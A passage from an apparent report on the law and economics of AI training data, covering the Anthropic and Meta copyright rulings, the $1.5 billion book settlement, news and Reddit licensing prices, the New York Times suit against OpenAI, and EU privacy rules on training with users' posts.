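|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Favours fair use | Favours | Against | Favours |
| Nature of the work | Against | Slightly against | Against | Against |
| Amount copied | Favours | Favours | Against | Favours |
| Effect on the market | Favours | Neutral | Against | Favours, for lack of evidence |
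| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use | Fair use |

Alsup called training "exceedingly transformative", because Anthropic copied the books to build a system that writes new text, a very different purpose from reading them. He assumed that the models had memorised much of the text they were trained on. But the authors did not claim that Claude had ever given users a copy of their work, and Anthropic's software filtered Claude's output to prevent this. Alsup wrote that if Claude had given users such copies, "this would be a different case".

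The scans were fair use for a narrower reason, which was that they replaced print copies without adding to the number of copies. Anthropic had bought each print copy and was entitled to keep it indefinitely. It replaced the paper with a file that took up less space and was easier to search, destroyed the original and gave the file to nobody else. The authors might have preferred to sell a digital edition at a higher price, but Alsup held that copyright does not entitle them to charge different buyers different prices for the same book.

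Neither reason applied to the pirated books. Anthropic had never owned a copy that the files could replace, and each download took the place of a sale. Anthropic argued that it had acquired the books for training, so the fair use of the training copies should cover the downloads too. Alsup disagreed because the company had kept every book, including those it had decided never to train on, in a general library that its engineers could use for other things.

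He also doubted that any developer could justify pirating a book it could have bought, even if it trained on the file immediately and then deleted it. But he did not need to decide that, because Anthropic had kept all the pirated files. Buying a copy later would not undo the infringement, though it might reduce the damages. He ordered a trial over the pirated library.

### Kadrey v. Meta

Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz, sued Meta over the books it took from shadow libraries. Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta but wrote that training on copyrighted books without permission would probably be illegal in most cases. Meta won because these particular authors' arguments and evidence were inadequate. Chhabria considered three ways Meta might have harmed the market for their books.

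1. Llama might reproduce the books, so that people could read them without paying. Neither side's expert could get it to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of them.
2. Meta had deprived the authors of licence fees for training. Chhabria rejected this as circular, because any use at all would harm the market if the lost fee for that use counted as harm.
3. People could use Llama to flood the market with competing books, even if none of them copied the originals. He thought this argument, known as market dilution, would often win.

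The authors had not mentioned market dilution in their complaint. According to Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025), Chhabria asked about it repeatedly at the hearing, but the authors had almost no evidence. They had not shown that Llama could write whole books, that such books would compete with theirs, how many sales they might lose, or how much Llama's training on copyrighted books would add to the loss. Meta's expert had found no visible effect on sales after Llama 3's release.

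The finding that Llama could not reproduce the books might not hold for other authors. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that researchers could extract only 0.37% of Díaz's story collection *Drown* and about 5% of Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, but that the same model had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter novel. An author whose book a model can reproduce would have a much stronger version of the first argument.

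Chhabria also treated piracy differently from Alsup. He thought the downloads had to be judged by their purpose, and every download the authors identified had been for training or for testing whether the books were worth training on. The facts explain part of the difference, since Anthropic had built a permanent library for many purposes. But the judges also disagreed about the law. Alsup doubted that even a download used only for training could be fair, while Chhabria held that Meta's downloads were.

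Two days later Chhabria dismissed a claim that Meta had unlawfully removed copyright information from the books, as Sookman (2025) reports. The authors could still pursue a claim that Meta had distributed pirated books as well as copying them. Meta had used BitTorrent, which by default uploads pieces of a file to other users while downloading the rest. The ruling covered only the thirteen authors, so anyone else whose books Meta used remained free to sue.

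### The $1.5 billion settlement

After the June ruling, Alsup allowed the case against Anthropic to go ahead as a class action for copyright owners of books in the LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror downloads. The class covered only books with a timely US copyright registration, and each title counted once, which reduced seven million copies to about 482,000 books.

The law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each work and reserves the highest amounts for deliberate infringement. Anthropic therefore faced a minimum of about $360 million if it lost and a theoretical maximum of $72 billion. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion, roughly four times the minimum, and Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025.

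On July 20, 2026, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case after Alsup retired, gave final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors. By then authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books, AP (2026) reported. The judge rejected objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers' share too large, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026). The settlement is the largest known in a US copyright case, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026).

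Mills (2026) reports in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that Anthropic also had to destroy the pirated files. It did not have to withdraw or retrain its models. The agreement settled claims over what the company had already done with the books and gave it no licence for future training.

Dividing $1.5 billion by 482,000 books gives about $3,100 per book, before lawyers' fees. The table compares this with the other ways of getting a book, counting each book as 138,000 tokens.

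| Route | Cost per book | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a used copy and scanning it | About $10 | About $70 |
| Anthropic's settlement | $3,100 | $22,500 |
| HarperCollins licence for three years | $5,000 | $36,000 |

Piracy cost Anthropic about 300 times as much as buying and scanning the books would have. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer can train as freely on a $10 copy as under a $5,000 licence, and can use the copy indefinitely. If other courts agree, publishers will struggle to sell training licences for books that anyone can buy second-hand, unless they offer extras such as clean files, unpublished material or protection from lawsuits.

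One copy of each of the 130 million books that Google counted would cost $1.3 billion at $10 each, less than the settlement. No company could buy them all, because many survive only in a few libraries, but at that price, lawful copies of the books on sale would be a minor expense for a leading developer. The limit is the amount of text in books, since even all 130 million would supply only slightly more tokens than Meta used for Llama 3.

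### What authors and developers argue

Authors say that developers took books for free that they would otherwise have paid for, and cite the $100 million that Meta considered spending. Developers reply that negotiating with so many authors would cost more than the books are worth to them. Vanity Fair reported in April 2025 that Meta's expert estimated that a single book changed a model's performance by less than 0.06%, no more than random variation.

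The authors answer that a developer never wants just one book. A collection can be valuable even if nobody would notice the loss of any single title, and publishers could license thousands at a time. Chhabria agreed that such a market would probably develop if developers had no free alternative. He called the idea that having to pay would stop progress in AI "nonsense", because companies expecting billions in revenue would find a way to compensate authors. The HarperCollins offer supports his view that publishers can organise such deals, though it covered few titles and would be hard to extend to millions at the same price.

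Both judges held that authors had no right to the fees from a licensing market, even if such a market could exist. In September 2026, an appeals court gave more weight to an emerging licensing market, but that case was about a legal search tool that did not generate text.

Developers also compare a model to a person who reads many books and then writes something new. Alsup found this persuasive. He wrote that nobody pays an author again each time they remember a book or draw on its style, and that teaching schoolchildren to write well also produces competing works. The authors reply that no pupil can turn out thousands of books a day. Chhabria agreed with them on this point and called the comparison "inapt". He expected readers who want Agatha Christie to keep buying her novels, but thought a flood of machine-written mysteries could keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed.

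The two sides also disagree about whether developers need these books. The authors told Alsup that Anthropic could have trained on other books or no books. He accepted that the company could have hired writers, improved weaker text or spent more on computation. But the legal test is only whether the copying was reasonably necessary, and he found that it was, given how much good writing it takes to train a model.

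Evidence about how much books improve a model creates difficulties for both developers and authors. If books help a lot, developers have a better reason to copy them, but they should also be able to pay, and authors can more plausibly blame the copying for the competition they face. If a model does nearly as well without copyrighted books, as the Common Pile results suggest for small models, developers have less need to copy them. But authors would then struggle to show that copying caused their losses, because a model trained without their work could flood the market with competing books almost as easily.

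## News and forum archives sold under licence

News publishers began licensing their archives to AI developers in 2023, more than a year before HarperCollins made its offer to authors. A newspaper usually owns the copyright in what its staff write, so it can license decades of articles in a single contract. Online forums can license their users' posts because users agree to terms of service that let the company reuse what they post.

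### The main deals

The Associated Press (AP), a news agency, signed a licensing deal with OpenAI in July 2023. OpenAI got part of AP's text archive, which according to Axios went back to 1985, and AP got access to OpenAI's technology. Neither side disclosed a price. Axel Springer, the German owner of Politico, Business Insider and Bild, signed a deal in December. OpenAI could train on its articles, and ChatGPT could summarise new ones, including paywalled ones, with a credit and a link. Bloomberg put the value at tens of millions of euros over three years.

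News Corp's agreement with OpenAI, from May 2024, was much larger. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported that it could be worth more than $250 million over five years, some of it in credits for using OpenAI's products. The New York Times did not make a deal until May 2025, when it signed with Amazon while suing OpenAI and Microsoft. Amazon may train its models on the newspaper's articles and recipes and on its sports site, The Athletic, and may show summaries and short excerpts in products such as Alexa. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Amazon would pay $20 million to $25 million a year.

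Academic publishers earned comparable sums with less publicity. Informa, which owns Taylor & Francis, told investors in May 2024 that Microsoft would initially pay more than $10 million for access to its books and journals, with further payments until 2027. After a second deal, it expected more than $75 million from AI licences that year. Wiley's AI income rose from $23 million in its 2024 financial year to $40 million in the next. Academics often sign their copyright over to the publisher, and some Taylor & Francis authors complained to The Bookseller that nobody had told them about the Microsoft deal or let them opt out.

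The largest known seller is Reddit, a forum site. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay it about $60 million a year. When Reddit applied to list its shares that month, it disclosed that the licences it had signed in January were worth $203 million in total over two to three years. OpenAI signed a licence in May, and press reports put its price at about $70 million a year.

Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, also signed deals with Google and OpenAI in 2024 for undisclosed sums. Its users publish their answers under a Creative Commons licence that already lets anyone copy them with credit, provided adaptations carry the same licence, so the company was mainly selling a live, well-organised feed. When some users deleted their answers in protest, Stack Overflow restored the answers and suspended the users.

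### From training towards retrieval

The early deals covered training, usually together with retrieval. Several later ones mention only the use of articles in answers.

| Deal | Training | Use in answers |
|---|---|---|
| AP and OpenAI, July 2023 | Yes | Not announced |
| Axel Springer and OpenAI, December 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Reddit and Google, early 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| News Corp and OpenAI, May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
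| AP and Google, January 2025 | Not announced | Yes |
| Agence France-Presse and Mistral, January 2025 | No | Yes |
| The Washington Post and OpenAI, April 2025 | Not announced | Yes |
| The New York Times and Amazon, May 2025 | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI wanted AP's archive, whereas Google later wanted a live feed of its news for the Gemini app. Agence France-Presse, the French news agency, gives Mistral's chatbot about 2,300 stories a day in six languages, and Mistral can disconnect the feed when the contract ends. Removing the stories from a model that had trained on them would be much harder, which is one reason for a publisher to prefer retrieval to training. In December 2025 Meta signed deals with several publishers, including CNN, Fox News and Le Monde, to supply current news to its assistant.

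News publishers signed more deals with AI companies in 2026. Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*, lists an agreement worth up to $50 million a year that lets Meta use News Corp content in AI products. That use could include training, retrieval or both. Microsoft signed Nine Entertainment of Australia, and Google signed CNN and the British publisher Reach. OpenAI signed India's two largest newspaper groups and will reportedly pay about $5 million a year to the publisher of the Times of India and $3 million to the Indian Express Group.

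Contracts are usually confidential, so a company may have bought training rights without announcing them. Still, the shift towards retrieval suits both sides. A model's training data doesn't cover events after its training ended, so the developer needs permission to use each day's news. Publishers can sell that permission more easily than an archive the developer has already copied from the web.

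### How much text a newspaper holds

The New York Times has published more than 13 million articles since 1851. If they average 600 words, the calculation is:

13 million articles × 600 words ÷ 0.8 words per token ≈ 9.75 billion tokens

By this estimate, the newspaper archive holds almost exactly as much text as the million hours of YouTube speech that OpenAI reportedly transcribed, or 0.002% of the text on the indexed web. The true figure may be lower, since many of the older items were notices of a few lines, but even doubling it would not change the forecasts. Few newspapers have an archive this large, and a thousand such archives would delay the shortage by about a week.

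The New York Times also adds text slowly. A collection it released for researchers contains 1.8 million articles from January 1987 to June 2007, or about 88,000 a year. At the same average length, that comes to 66 million tokens a year, less than 0.0002% of the 40 trillion tokens used to train Llama 4 Scout.

Developers had only parts of many of these archives. The newspaper says in its complaint against OpenAI that its website supplied 100 million tokens to a filtered collection of web pages from 2019, more than any other proprietary source. That is about 1% of the archive. Developers combined many such collections, so they probably had much more of it, but a licence could still give them old articles that web crawlers had missed.

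Scholarly articles contain far more text. The researcher Arif Jinha estimated in 2010 that academics had published 50 million of them. With around three million more each year since then, the total would now be about 100 million. If each has 6,000 words, they come to 750 billion tokens. The articles are spread across many publishers, and some are already free to read.

### How much text Reddit holds

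Villalobos and colleagues included Reddit in their 2024 forecast as a check on their estimates for closed platforms. They printed a rate of 60,000 posts and 500,000 comments a day, with averages of 48 and 21 tokens. Those numbers give:

(60,000 × 48 + 500,000 × 21) × 365 ≈ 4.9 billion tokens a year

The paper gives 75 billion a year, 15 times what its inputs imply, and about 600 billion in total. Either the inputs or the result must be wrong, and Reddit's own counts suggest it is probably the inputs. Reddit (2026) told investors in July that the site held 26 billion posts and comments, and that users had added a billion since the first quarter. A billion a quarter is about 11 million a day, 20 times the rate printed in the paper.

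With the paper's mix of posts and comments, the average item has about 24 tokens, so Reddit would hold about 620 billion tokens and add 96 billion a year. The forecasters' total therefore looks about right, or a little high for 2024, although it doesn't follow from their printed inputs. Reddit was also one of the four platforms behind the estimate of 760 trillion tokens on closed platforms, which would have fallen by half if the printed inputs had been correct.

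| Source | Tokens | Compared with the text of the indexed web |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times archive | 9.75 billion | 0.002% |
| Stack Overflow and its sister sites | 20 billion | 0.004% |
| Reddit | 620 billion | 0.12% |
| All scholarly articles | 750 billion | 0.15% |

The figure for Stack Overflow comes from RedPajama, an open training dataset released in 2023. Reddit is large for a single site, but not all of its text is worth training on. Much of it is jokes, repetition and one-line replies, and moderators or users have removed some of it.

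A Reddit licence does not enlarge the stock of training data. Search engines index the site, so the forecasts had already counted its text as part of the web. The same goes for Stack Overflow and for every news article outside a paywall. Licences for these sources add almost no text to the supply and mainly change who may use it and on what terms.

### The price per million tokens

Dividing a year's fee by the size of the archive gives a rough price per token. For The New York Times, $22.5 million (the middle of the reported range) divided by 9.75 billion tokens is about $2,300 per million tokens. For Reddit, Google's $60 million divided by 620 billion tokens is about $100 per million. A buyer that already has the archive might care only about new text, which makes the price per useful token much higher.

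| Licence | Fee per year | Per million tokens in the archive | Per million tokens added each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins, one title | $1,667 | $12,000 | None added |
| The New York Times to Amazon | $22.5 million | $2,300 | $340,000 |
| Reddit to Google | $60 million | $100 | $600 |

Per token, Amazon pays over 20 times as much for the news archive as Google pays for Reddit, and over 500 times as much for new text. The per-token prices for news are somewhat too high because they leave out recipes and The Athletic, which Amazon also gets. Reddit's per-token price was higher when Google signed, because the site was smaller. But no plausible correction would bring the news and Reddit prices close together.

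These rates are too high for any developer to license a whole training dataset. Ten trillion tokens would cost about $1 billion a year at Reddit's price and $23 billion at the newspaper's. Buyers must therefore be paying for something besides the number of tokens.

### What the buyer gets

Some of the licensed text is new. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in 2023 that models did worse on text written some years after their training data, and that further training on the new task didn't fully make up for it. A live feed helps, but 66 million tokens a year from one newspaper can have only a small effect on a model's parameters.

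The same feed is worth more in retrieval. A 750-token article could help answer a million questions on election day. Its value then depends on how many people ask and how much they trust the answer, so a buyer might reasonably pay $340,000 per million tokens for news.

Reddit offers both kinds of use. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said on the July call that buyers use the data for training, for post-training ("to teach models how to talk"), for checking answers against real discussions and as a search index. Users' votes are also useful because they show what people preferred. OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 model, on about eight million web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three net upvotes. Stanford researchers later used votes in 18 Reddit communities to create 385,000 pairs of replies, each marked to show which reply people preferred, for use in post-training.

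No developer has published a comparison of a leading model trained with and without a licensed archive. The Norwegian study found a clear benefit from newspapers, but this is much weaker evidence about English, where developers have plenty of other text.

A licence also gives the developer clean files, with dates and authors attached, without having to get past a paywall or a block on its crawler. It may end or prevent a lawsuit too. Tobitt reports that the Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its case against OpenAI by signing an agreement with the company.

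This last benefit could account for most of the price. Amazon pays about $1.73 per New York Times article per year. Even a 1% chance of paying the legal minimum of $750 in damages has an expected cost of $7.50 per article, more than four years of Amazon's fees. The comparison holds only if the newspaper has registered the articles and the licence also settles old claims.

### Reddit's licensing revenue

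Reddit reports its licensing income under "other revenue", which also includes subscriptions but, according to PPC Land, consists mainly of data licences. Other revenue was $15.2 million in 2023, $114.7 million in 2024 and $140.0 million in 2025 (Reddit, 2026). Before OpenAI became a customer, Reddit had told investors to expect at least $66.4 million in 2024 from the licences it signed that January.

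Growth in Reddit's "other" revenue then slowed to 22% in 2025, while advertising revenue grew 74%. Growth picked up again in 2026. Other revenue reached $43 million in the second quarter and $48 million in the third, which was 35% more than a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*). It totalled about $165 million over the four quarters to September 2026, or 5% of Reddit's revenue.

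The original contracts are close to ending. At the close of 2025, customers with long contracts, mainly for content, still owed Reddit $143.7 million. Reddit expected to earn $118.9 million of that in 2026 and $24.8 million in 2027, about two and a half months of revenue at the 2026 rate. On the July call, an analyst asked about renewals early in the first quarter.

Huffman would not promise that Reddit would still be licensing data to Google and OpenAI in 2027. He said that "the range of outcomes is wide" and that more companies had become interested in the data. Besides money, Reddit wants visitors from Google search, which has been sending fewer as Google answers more questions itself. In a new agreement, Reddit could accept a lower fee in exchange for more visitors, or ask for a higher fee to make up for the lost visits.

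Reddit is also closing the free routes to its data. MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026) reports that Reddit planned to retire its RSS feeds, which let software follow new posts, in November 2026. It will honour existing agreements but end its old public interface for collecting data in March 2027. After that, a company that wants Reddit's text in bulk will have to buy it, find an older copy or scrape the site against Reddit's wishes.

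### Reddit's suits against Anthropic and Perplexity

Reddit has sued some of the companies it accuses of choosing the last option. Its users own their posts and have given Reddit only a non-exclusive licence, so it generally can't sue for copyright infringement and has had to find other grounds.

In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court, mainly for breaking its user agreement, for unjust enrichment and for burdening its servers. Reddit alleged that Anthropic's software had visited the site more than 100,000 times after the company said it had blocked its crawlers from the site. Reddit also cited a 2021 paper in which Anthropic researchers listed the Reddit communities with the most useful text. Anthropic disputed the claims.

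In a second suit, filed in New York that October, Reddit accused three data-collection companies, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, of evading Google's protections to copy Reddit posts from its search results. It also accused the AI search company Perplexity of buying such data. Reddit had made a test post that only Google's search engine could reach, and it says the contents appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours.

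In this case Reddit relies on Section 1201, as the YouTube creators do. Perplexity said it summarises and cites Reddit discussions and doesn't train models on them, so the dispute is about retrieval. According to Tobitt, a judge has since refused to dismiss the case, finding it plausible that Perplexity conspired with the scrapers to bypass access controls. If Reddit wins, developers will have a stronger reason to buy retrieval licences, even for pages anyone can read on the web.

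### The New York Times v. OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, after months of licensing talks failed. It accused them of copying millions of articles to train their models. It also complained that ChatGPT could reproduce articles almost word for word, that search features built on the models let readers get the substance of an article without visiting its website, and that the models sometimes attributed false statements to the newspaper.

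The main exhibit in the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI contained 100 examples in which GPT-4, given the opening of an article, reproduced long passages of the original. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts, with prompts that no ordinary user would write, and called such copying a rare bug that it was working to fix. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, which the publishers could use to check how often users received copied text.

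In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein let the main copyright claims go ahead and dismissed some of the others. Other publishers had joined by then, including the Daily News of New York. The New York Times reported spending $10.8 million on its generative AI cases in 2024, about half of what Amazon would later agree to pay it each year.

*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by late 2026 the news plaintiffs were suing over 10.8 million works and seeking damages for each article. At the minimum of $750 per work, damages would total $8.1 billion, more than five times Anthropic's settlement over books. But the law counts a compilation as one work when setting damages. If Judge Stein treated each day's newspaper as a compilation, the total would be far lower. The publishers can answer that they also publish each article separately online,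 which has mattered to New York courts in similar disputes over music.

Each side has asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Stein can grant it only if the important facts are not in dispute.

On October 30 OpenAI accused the newspaper of seeking "an undeserved payday" and published excerpts from 20 outside briefs that support fair use. Those who filed the briefs include library associations, the American Council of the Blind, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, several law professors, and Khosla Ventures, an early investor in OpenAI. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, calls training "among the most clearly transformative uses a court has been asked to evaluate", because developers analyse the works and don't distribute them. Several of the briefs also argue against market dilution, the theory that Judge Chhabria raised in the case against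 Meta.

The US government filed in support of fair use too, although the Copyright Office had been more cautious in 2025. The government's position doesn't bind Stein, but it may encourage developers to hold out for lower prices.

The publishers have a more direct argument about market harm than the authors who sued Meta, because they can point to readers who ask ChatGPT what happened and then don't open the article. They also cite the licences OpenAI has already bought as proof of a market that unlicensed copying undermines. OpenAI can reply that anyone may repeat facts, and that publishers would lose these visits whatever text the model had trained on, because of the way ChatGPT answers questions.

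The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, argues in a brief supporting neither party that training the models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. Such a ruling would match the direction the licensing market has been moving.

### What a ruling would do to prices

If Stein finds that training is fair use, licences to train on text that developers can lawfully obtain will lose most of their value. Developers would still pay for material behind a paywall and for a convenient feed, but no longer for permission to train. The price might fall towards the cost of a subscription and some clean files, much as Alsup's ruling let developers train on a $10 second-hand book. Retrieval licences would keep their value unless Stein also approved ChatGPT's use of articles in its answers.

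If he rules for the publishers on training, prices should rise at first, because OpenAI would need to settle old claims as well as buy future rights. The rise would be limited because a newspaper archive is a tiny part of a training set, and a developer could leave it out of the next model if the price were too high. The publishers would have the most bargaining power over models that OpenAI had already trained and couldn't easily replace.

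Stein could also rule that a jury must decide some of the facts, such as how much readership the publishers lost. Licence prices would then continue to reflect each side's guess about the verdict. An appeal is likely after any of these rulings, so even a clear win would not settle prices immediately.

Tobitt reports that USA Today Co, Newsday, the Seattle Times and the owners of about 400 local titles have sued OpenAI, and that a group of Canadian publishers has sued Anthropic. A ruling that training is fair use would weaken most of these cases. Joining a suit may be the only way for a small publisher to get a developer's attention, since most of the known deals have gone to large groups.

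### The predicted market and the known sales

In April 2024 Reuters cited an estimate by Business Research Insights, a market research firm, that companies were spending about $2.5 billion a year on AI data and might spend close to $30 billion within a decade. If spending grew at a steady rate between those figures, it would rise about 28% a year and reach roughly $4 billion in 2026.

The known sales of news, academic and forum text are far smaller. They come to a little over $400 million, counting Reddit's $165 million, up to $100 million from News Corp's two deals, $20 million to $25 million from Amazon, $8 million from the two Indian deals, and the most recent annual figures above for Informa and Wiley. Some of these figures are maximum values or totals from earlier years, and many other publishers have not disclosed their fees.

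The two totals aren't directly comparable, because the estimate also covered photographs, video and other kinds of data. But undisclosed text licences would have to be worth several times the disclosed ones to make up half of a $4 billion market. That seems unlikely, since the largest sellers are mostly public companies that like to tell their shareholders about such income. Reddit accounts for about two fifths of the known total, and most of its licensing contracts expire in early 2027.

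## User data: posts, private messages and chats with AI assistants

Reddit sells its users' posts to other companies, but Meta, X and LinkedIn mainly use their users' posts to build their own AI products or those of a sister company. These platforms also carry private messages. AI developers have a newer kind of user data, the chats people have with their assistants.

In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues wrote that private data such as instant messages was "unlikely to be used at scale", citing privacy law, the poor quality of social media posts and the division of the data among rival owners. So far they have been right about private messages, mostly because of the law. But several of the largest developers now train on public posts, or on chats with their assistants, unless the user objects. Villalobos and colleagues partly foresaw this, suggesting that models might learn from the messages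 users send them. They added that models would probably need some such learning from the real world to surpass human knowledge of it.

### Public posts on Facebook and Instagram

Meta has the most posts. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in February 2024 that people had publicly shared hundreds of billions of images and tens of billions of videos on its services. Meta estimated that this was more data than Common Crawl, the free archive of web pages that most open training sets draw on.

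Meta stated in its documentation for Llama 3 that the training data contained no Meta user data. A year later, it listed public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, among the sources for Llama 4, but did not give their share of the total. By the forecasters' estimates, the two platforms hold about 108 trillion tokens of posts, many of which only friends can see. If a quarter are public, Meta could draw on 27 trillion tokens, about two thirds as many as it used to train Llama 4 Scout.

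A Meta executive told an Australian Senate committee in September 2024 that the company had used Australian adults' public posts going back to 2007 to train AI. Australians could not opt out, while Europeans could, because European law gives them a right to object.

That law also delayed Meta by about a year. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises Meta because the company's European headquarters is in Dublin. According to the *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), Meta told the Commission in March 2024 that it planned to train on Europeans' public posts. The Commission raised concerns, and Meta paused the plan in June. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, issued general criteria for judging such training. Meta revised its plan and began training on May 27, 2025.

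Before training began, Meta improved its objection form, gave users longer notice and added filters to the datasets and to the models' output. The Data Protection Commission also required a report, due that October, on how well these safeguards worked.

*Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), a guide from Hamburg's data protection regulator (HmbBfDI), reports that Meta planned to use adults' public posts, comments, photos, videos and captions, however old. Meta left out posts restricted to friends and public posts from the accounts of people under 18. Meta argued in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) that its models needed European posts to learn dialects, local knowledge and how different countries use humour and sarcasm.

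European users add little to the total amount of text. About 260 million of Facebook's 3 billion users live in the EU, so if they post as much as other people, they write less than a tenth of the text on the platform. Meta's argument about languages is stronger, because the Norwegian experiments with books and newspapers suggest that more text may help most in languages that have little of it.

### X and LinkedIn

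X, by contrast, started before it had settled matters with the regulator. In July 2024 users noticed a setting, switched on by default, that allowed X to train the Grok chatbot on their public posts. The Irish regulator took the company to court within weeks. TechRadar's *Grok AI is under investigation in the EU over potential GDPR violations* (2025) reports that X also faced at least nine privacy complaints that August, and that the case ended in September when X agreed to permanently limit its use of Europeans' data. The agreement covered posts that X had collected over about three months.

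It did not settle whether X could train on other posts. In April 2025 the Data Protection Commission (2025) began an inquiry into whether training Grok on Europeans' publicly accessible posts was lawful and whether X had been open about it.

LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, introduced a similar default setting in 2024 but at first left out users in the EU. In November 2025, it began training on their profile details and public posts, but not their private messages. The Dutch regulator urged users to object, noting that the data could go back to 2003, when people joining the site had no idea their data might be used to train AI. In January 2025, a customer sued LinkedIn, alleging that it had shared private messages for AI training. He dropped the case within days, after LinkedIn showed his lawyers evidence that it had not.

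### Whether posts make good training data

The prediction that posts would be poor training material has some experimental support. In October 2025, researchers from Texas A&M University, the University of Texas at Austin and Purdue University published *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, for which they further trained small language models on Twitter posts. A model given only short, popular posts scored 57.2% on a set of school science questions, compared with 74.9% for one given only longer posts that had attracted little attention.

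No developer would finish a model's training on tweets alone, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about the effect of a mixture in which posts are a small part. All of the models had trained on Twitter posts, and those given longer posts did far better. A platform could therefore improve its data considerably by selecting posts, though it would have fewer left.

### Training without consent in Europe

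Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for using personal data. Consent is one. Meta relies on another, called legitimate interest, which allows a company to use personal data without asking if it meets three conditions:

1. It has a real and lawful interest, which it has stated clearly and precisely.
2. It needs the data for that purpose, and no less intrusive method would work equally well.
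3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh its own interest.

Platforms let people opt out of having their data used to train AI models instead of asking permission first. Meta called this the most appropriate balance for data "at the scale necessary to train AI models" in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (2024). Few people would bother to give permission, so requiring consent would leave Meta with far less text.

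A German consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta's training. The court refused on May 23, 2025, four days before the training began. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the court accepted that developing and selling an AI assistant was a legitimate interest. It also found the data necessary for this purpose, because Meta had considered alternatives, such as AI-generated text, and shown that they would not work as well.

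In weighing the two sides, the court counted in Meta's favor that it removed names and telephone numbers, let people object before the training began, and used only posts that were already public. It also held that people who posted after June 26, 2024, when Facebook announced its plans, could expect this use. That reasoning doesn't cover a post from 2010, whose author had no such warning and had to rely on the right to object.

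The association also relied on the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms combine personal data from different services. The court found no violation of that law either. Meta was putting data from Facebook and Instagram into the same training set, but in the court's view it was not matching one person's records across the two. Freshfields (2025), another law firm, called the result convincing.

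Other lawyers and regulators had doubts. Mondaq (2025) points out that the ruling was preliminary and does not bind other courts. It also expects criticism of the court's decision to let Meta's interest prevail even though adults' posts about their health and families could contain sensitive information or data about children. Malta's regulator, the IDPC, was more sceptical. In *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training*, it questioned whether training was compatible with the purpose for which people had shared their posts, and whether Meta needed all public content regardless of its relevance.

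### What an objection does

A Facebook user can object to AI training on their data without giving a reason, and one objection covers all of the user's linked accounts. But the objection applies only to future training. Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) warns that developers cannot remove the influence of a person's data from a model already trained on it.

An objection also does not cover what other people post. If a friend publishes a photo of someone who has opted out, Meta can still use the photo unless the friend objects too or deletes it. People without an account can also object, but they have to fill in a more detailed form and supply supporting documents. In May 2025, the only way for Europeans to keep their conversations with Meta AI out of training was not to use it.

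### The proposed change to European law

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to address AI training explicitly. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on October 21 that the member states had agreed on their negotiating position. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes the proposed Article 88bis, which would let companies rely on legitimate interest when they develop or operate an AI system. Many already do, but the article would settle most of the dispute over whether they may.

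Under the Council's text, people could object to AI training regardless of the legal basis the company used. Sensitive data, such as information about health, would be allowed in a training set only if it was there incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

Another article concerns pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces each person's name. Such data would not count as personal when held by a company that could not work out who the people were, which could make it easier to sell user data to an AI developer. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council kept the general definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow.

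The Austrian privacy group noyb strongly opposes the plan. Its founder, Max Schrems, calls it "a digital expropriation of Europeans" in noyb's *AI* (2026). The group argues that the text assumes a company's interest in AI outweighs people's rights, that it would cover data from decades ago, and that its safeguards mostly repeat duties companies already have. According to KIberblick, however, companies would still have to weigh their interest against that of the people affected. If noyb's reading is right, the court in the Cologne case would have decided it under this text without considering the safeguards Meta had added.

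The two sides also disagree about how Germany voted. noyb writes that Germany supported the agreement, while Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Both could be partly right, because the package covers much more than AI, and Germany objected mainly to other parts, such as those on trade secrets and cookies.

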